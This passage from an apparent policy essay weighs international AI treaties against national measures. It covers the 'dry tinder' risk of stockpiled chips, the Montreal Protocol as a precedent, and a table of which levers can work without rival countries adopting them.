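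A long agreement could become dangerous if countries kept making chips but didn't use them to develop AI, because the unused computing power would pile up. If the agreement then collapsed, everyone could race much faster than before. Lifland and colleagues call this "dry tinder", and their plan includes a way for the parties to destroy one another's chips if the deal fails.

The best precedent for keeping a restricted activity from moving to countries outside a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so refusing to join meant losing customers. Every country eventually joined. An AI treaty could similarly deny chips to countries that do not join. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and countries did not expect the chemicals to help them win wars,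 as they might with AI. An AI treaty would also need much more intrusive inspections, and China has little reason to trust a partner that is trying to cut off its supply of chips.

### Which levers can work alone

| Lever | What it can do alone | What needs common rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company charters | Fix faults in the company's own models, refuse advertising | Long delays to capability research |
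| Public stakes | Share the profits | Slowing developers outside the scheme |
| Public AI behind the frontier | Provide open models and a fallback | Nothing for these uses |
| Fines and lawsuits | Reach any seller with money in the country | Harm from foreign models that anyone can download |
| Taxes and public purchasing | Favour hiring, set terms for every bidder | Caps on computing |
| Worker organising | Limit how an employer uses AI | Refusing military work that a rival would accept |
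| Data-centre bans | Protect local water and electricity bills | Reducing total computing power |

The levers that make AI more humane tend to work even if rivals don't adopt them, because they protect people in a particular place. A hospital in Ohio is bound by its nurses' contract whatever Chinese AI developers do. Rules against flattery are a partial exception, since a user who misses the flattery can download a model that still provides it.

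Safeguards against misuse work for a while even if rivals do not adopt them. An American developer that refuses to help hackers delays them until an open Chinese model can provide the same help, perhaps 6 to 12 months later.

Measures to slow the most dangerous research need the most support, but they don't all need a treaty first. A national rule could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together. If the estimates of China's dependence are right, the rule would keep most of its effect for about a year. After that, it would come under heavy pressure. Lifland and colleagues themselves say the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead.
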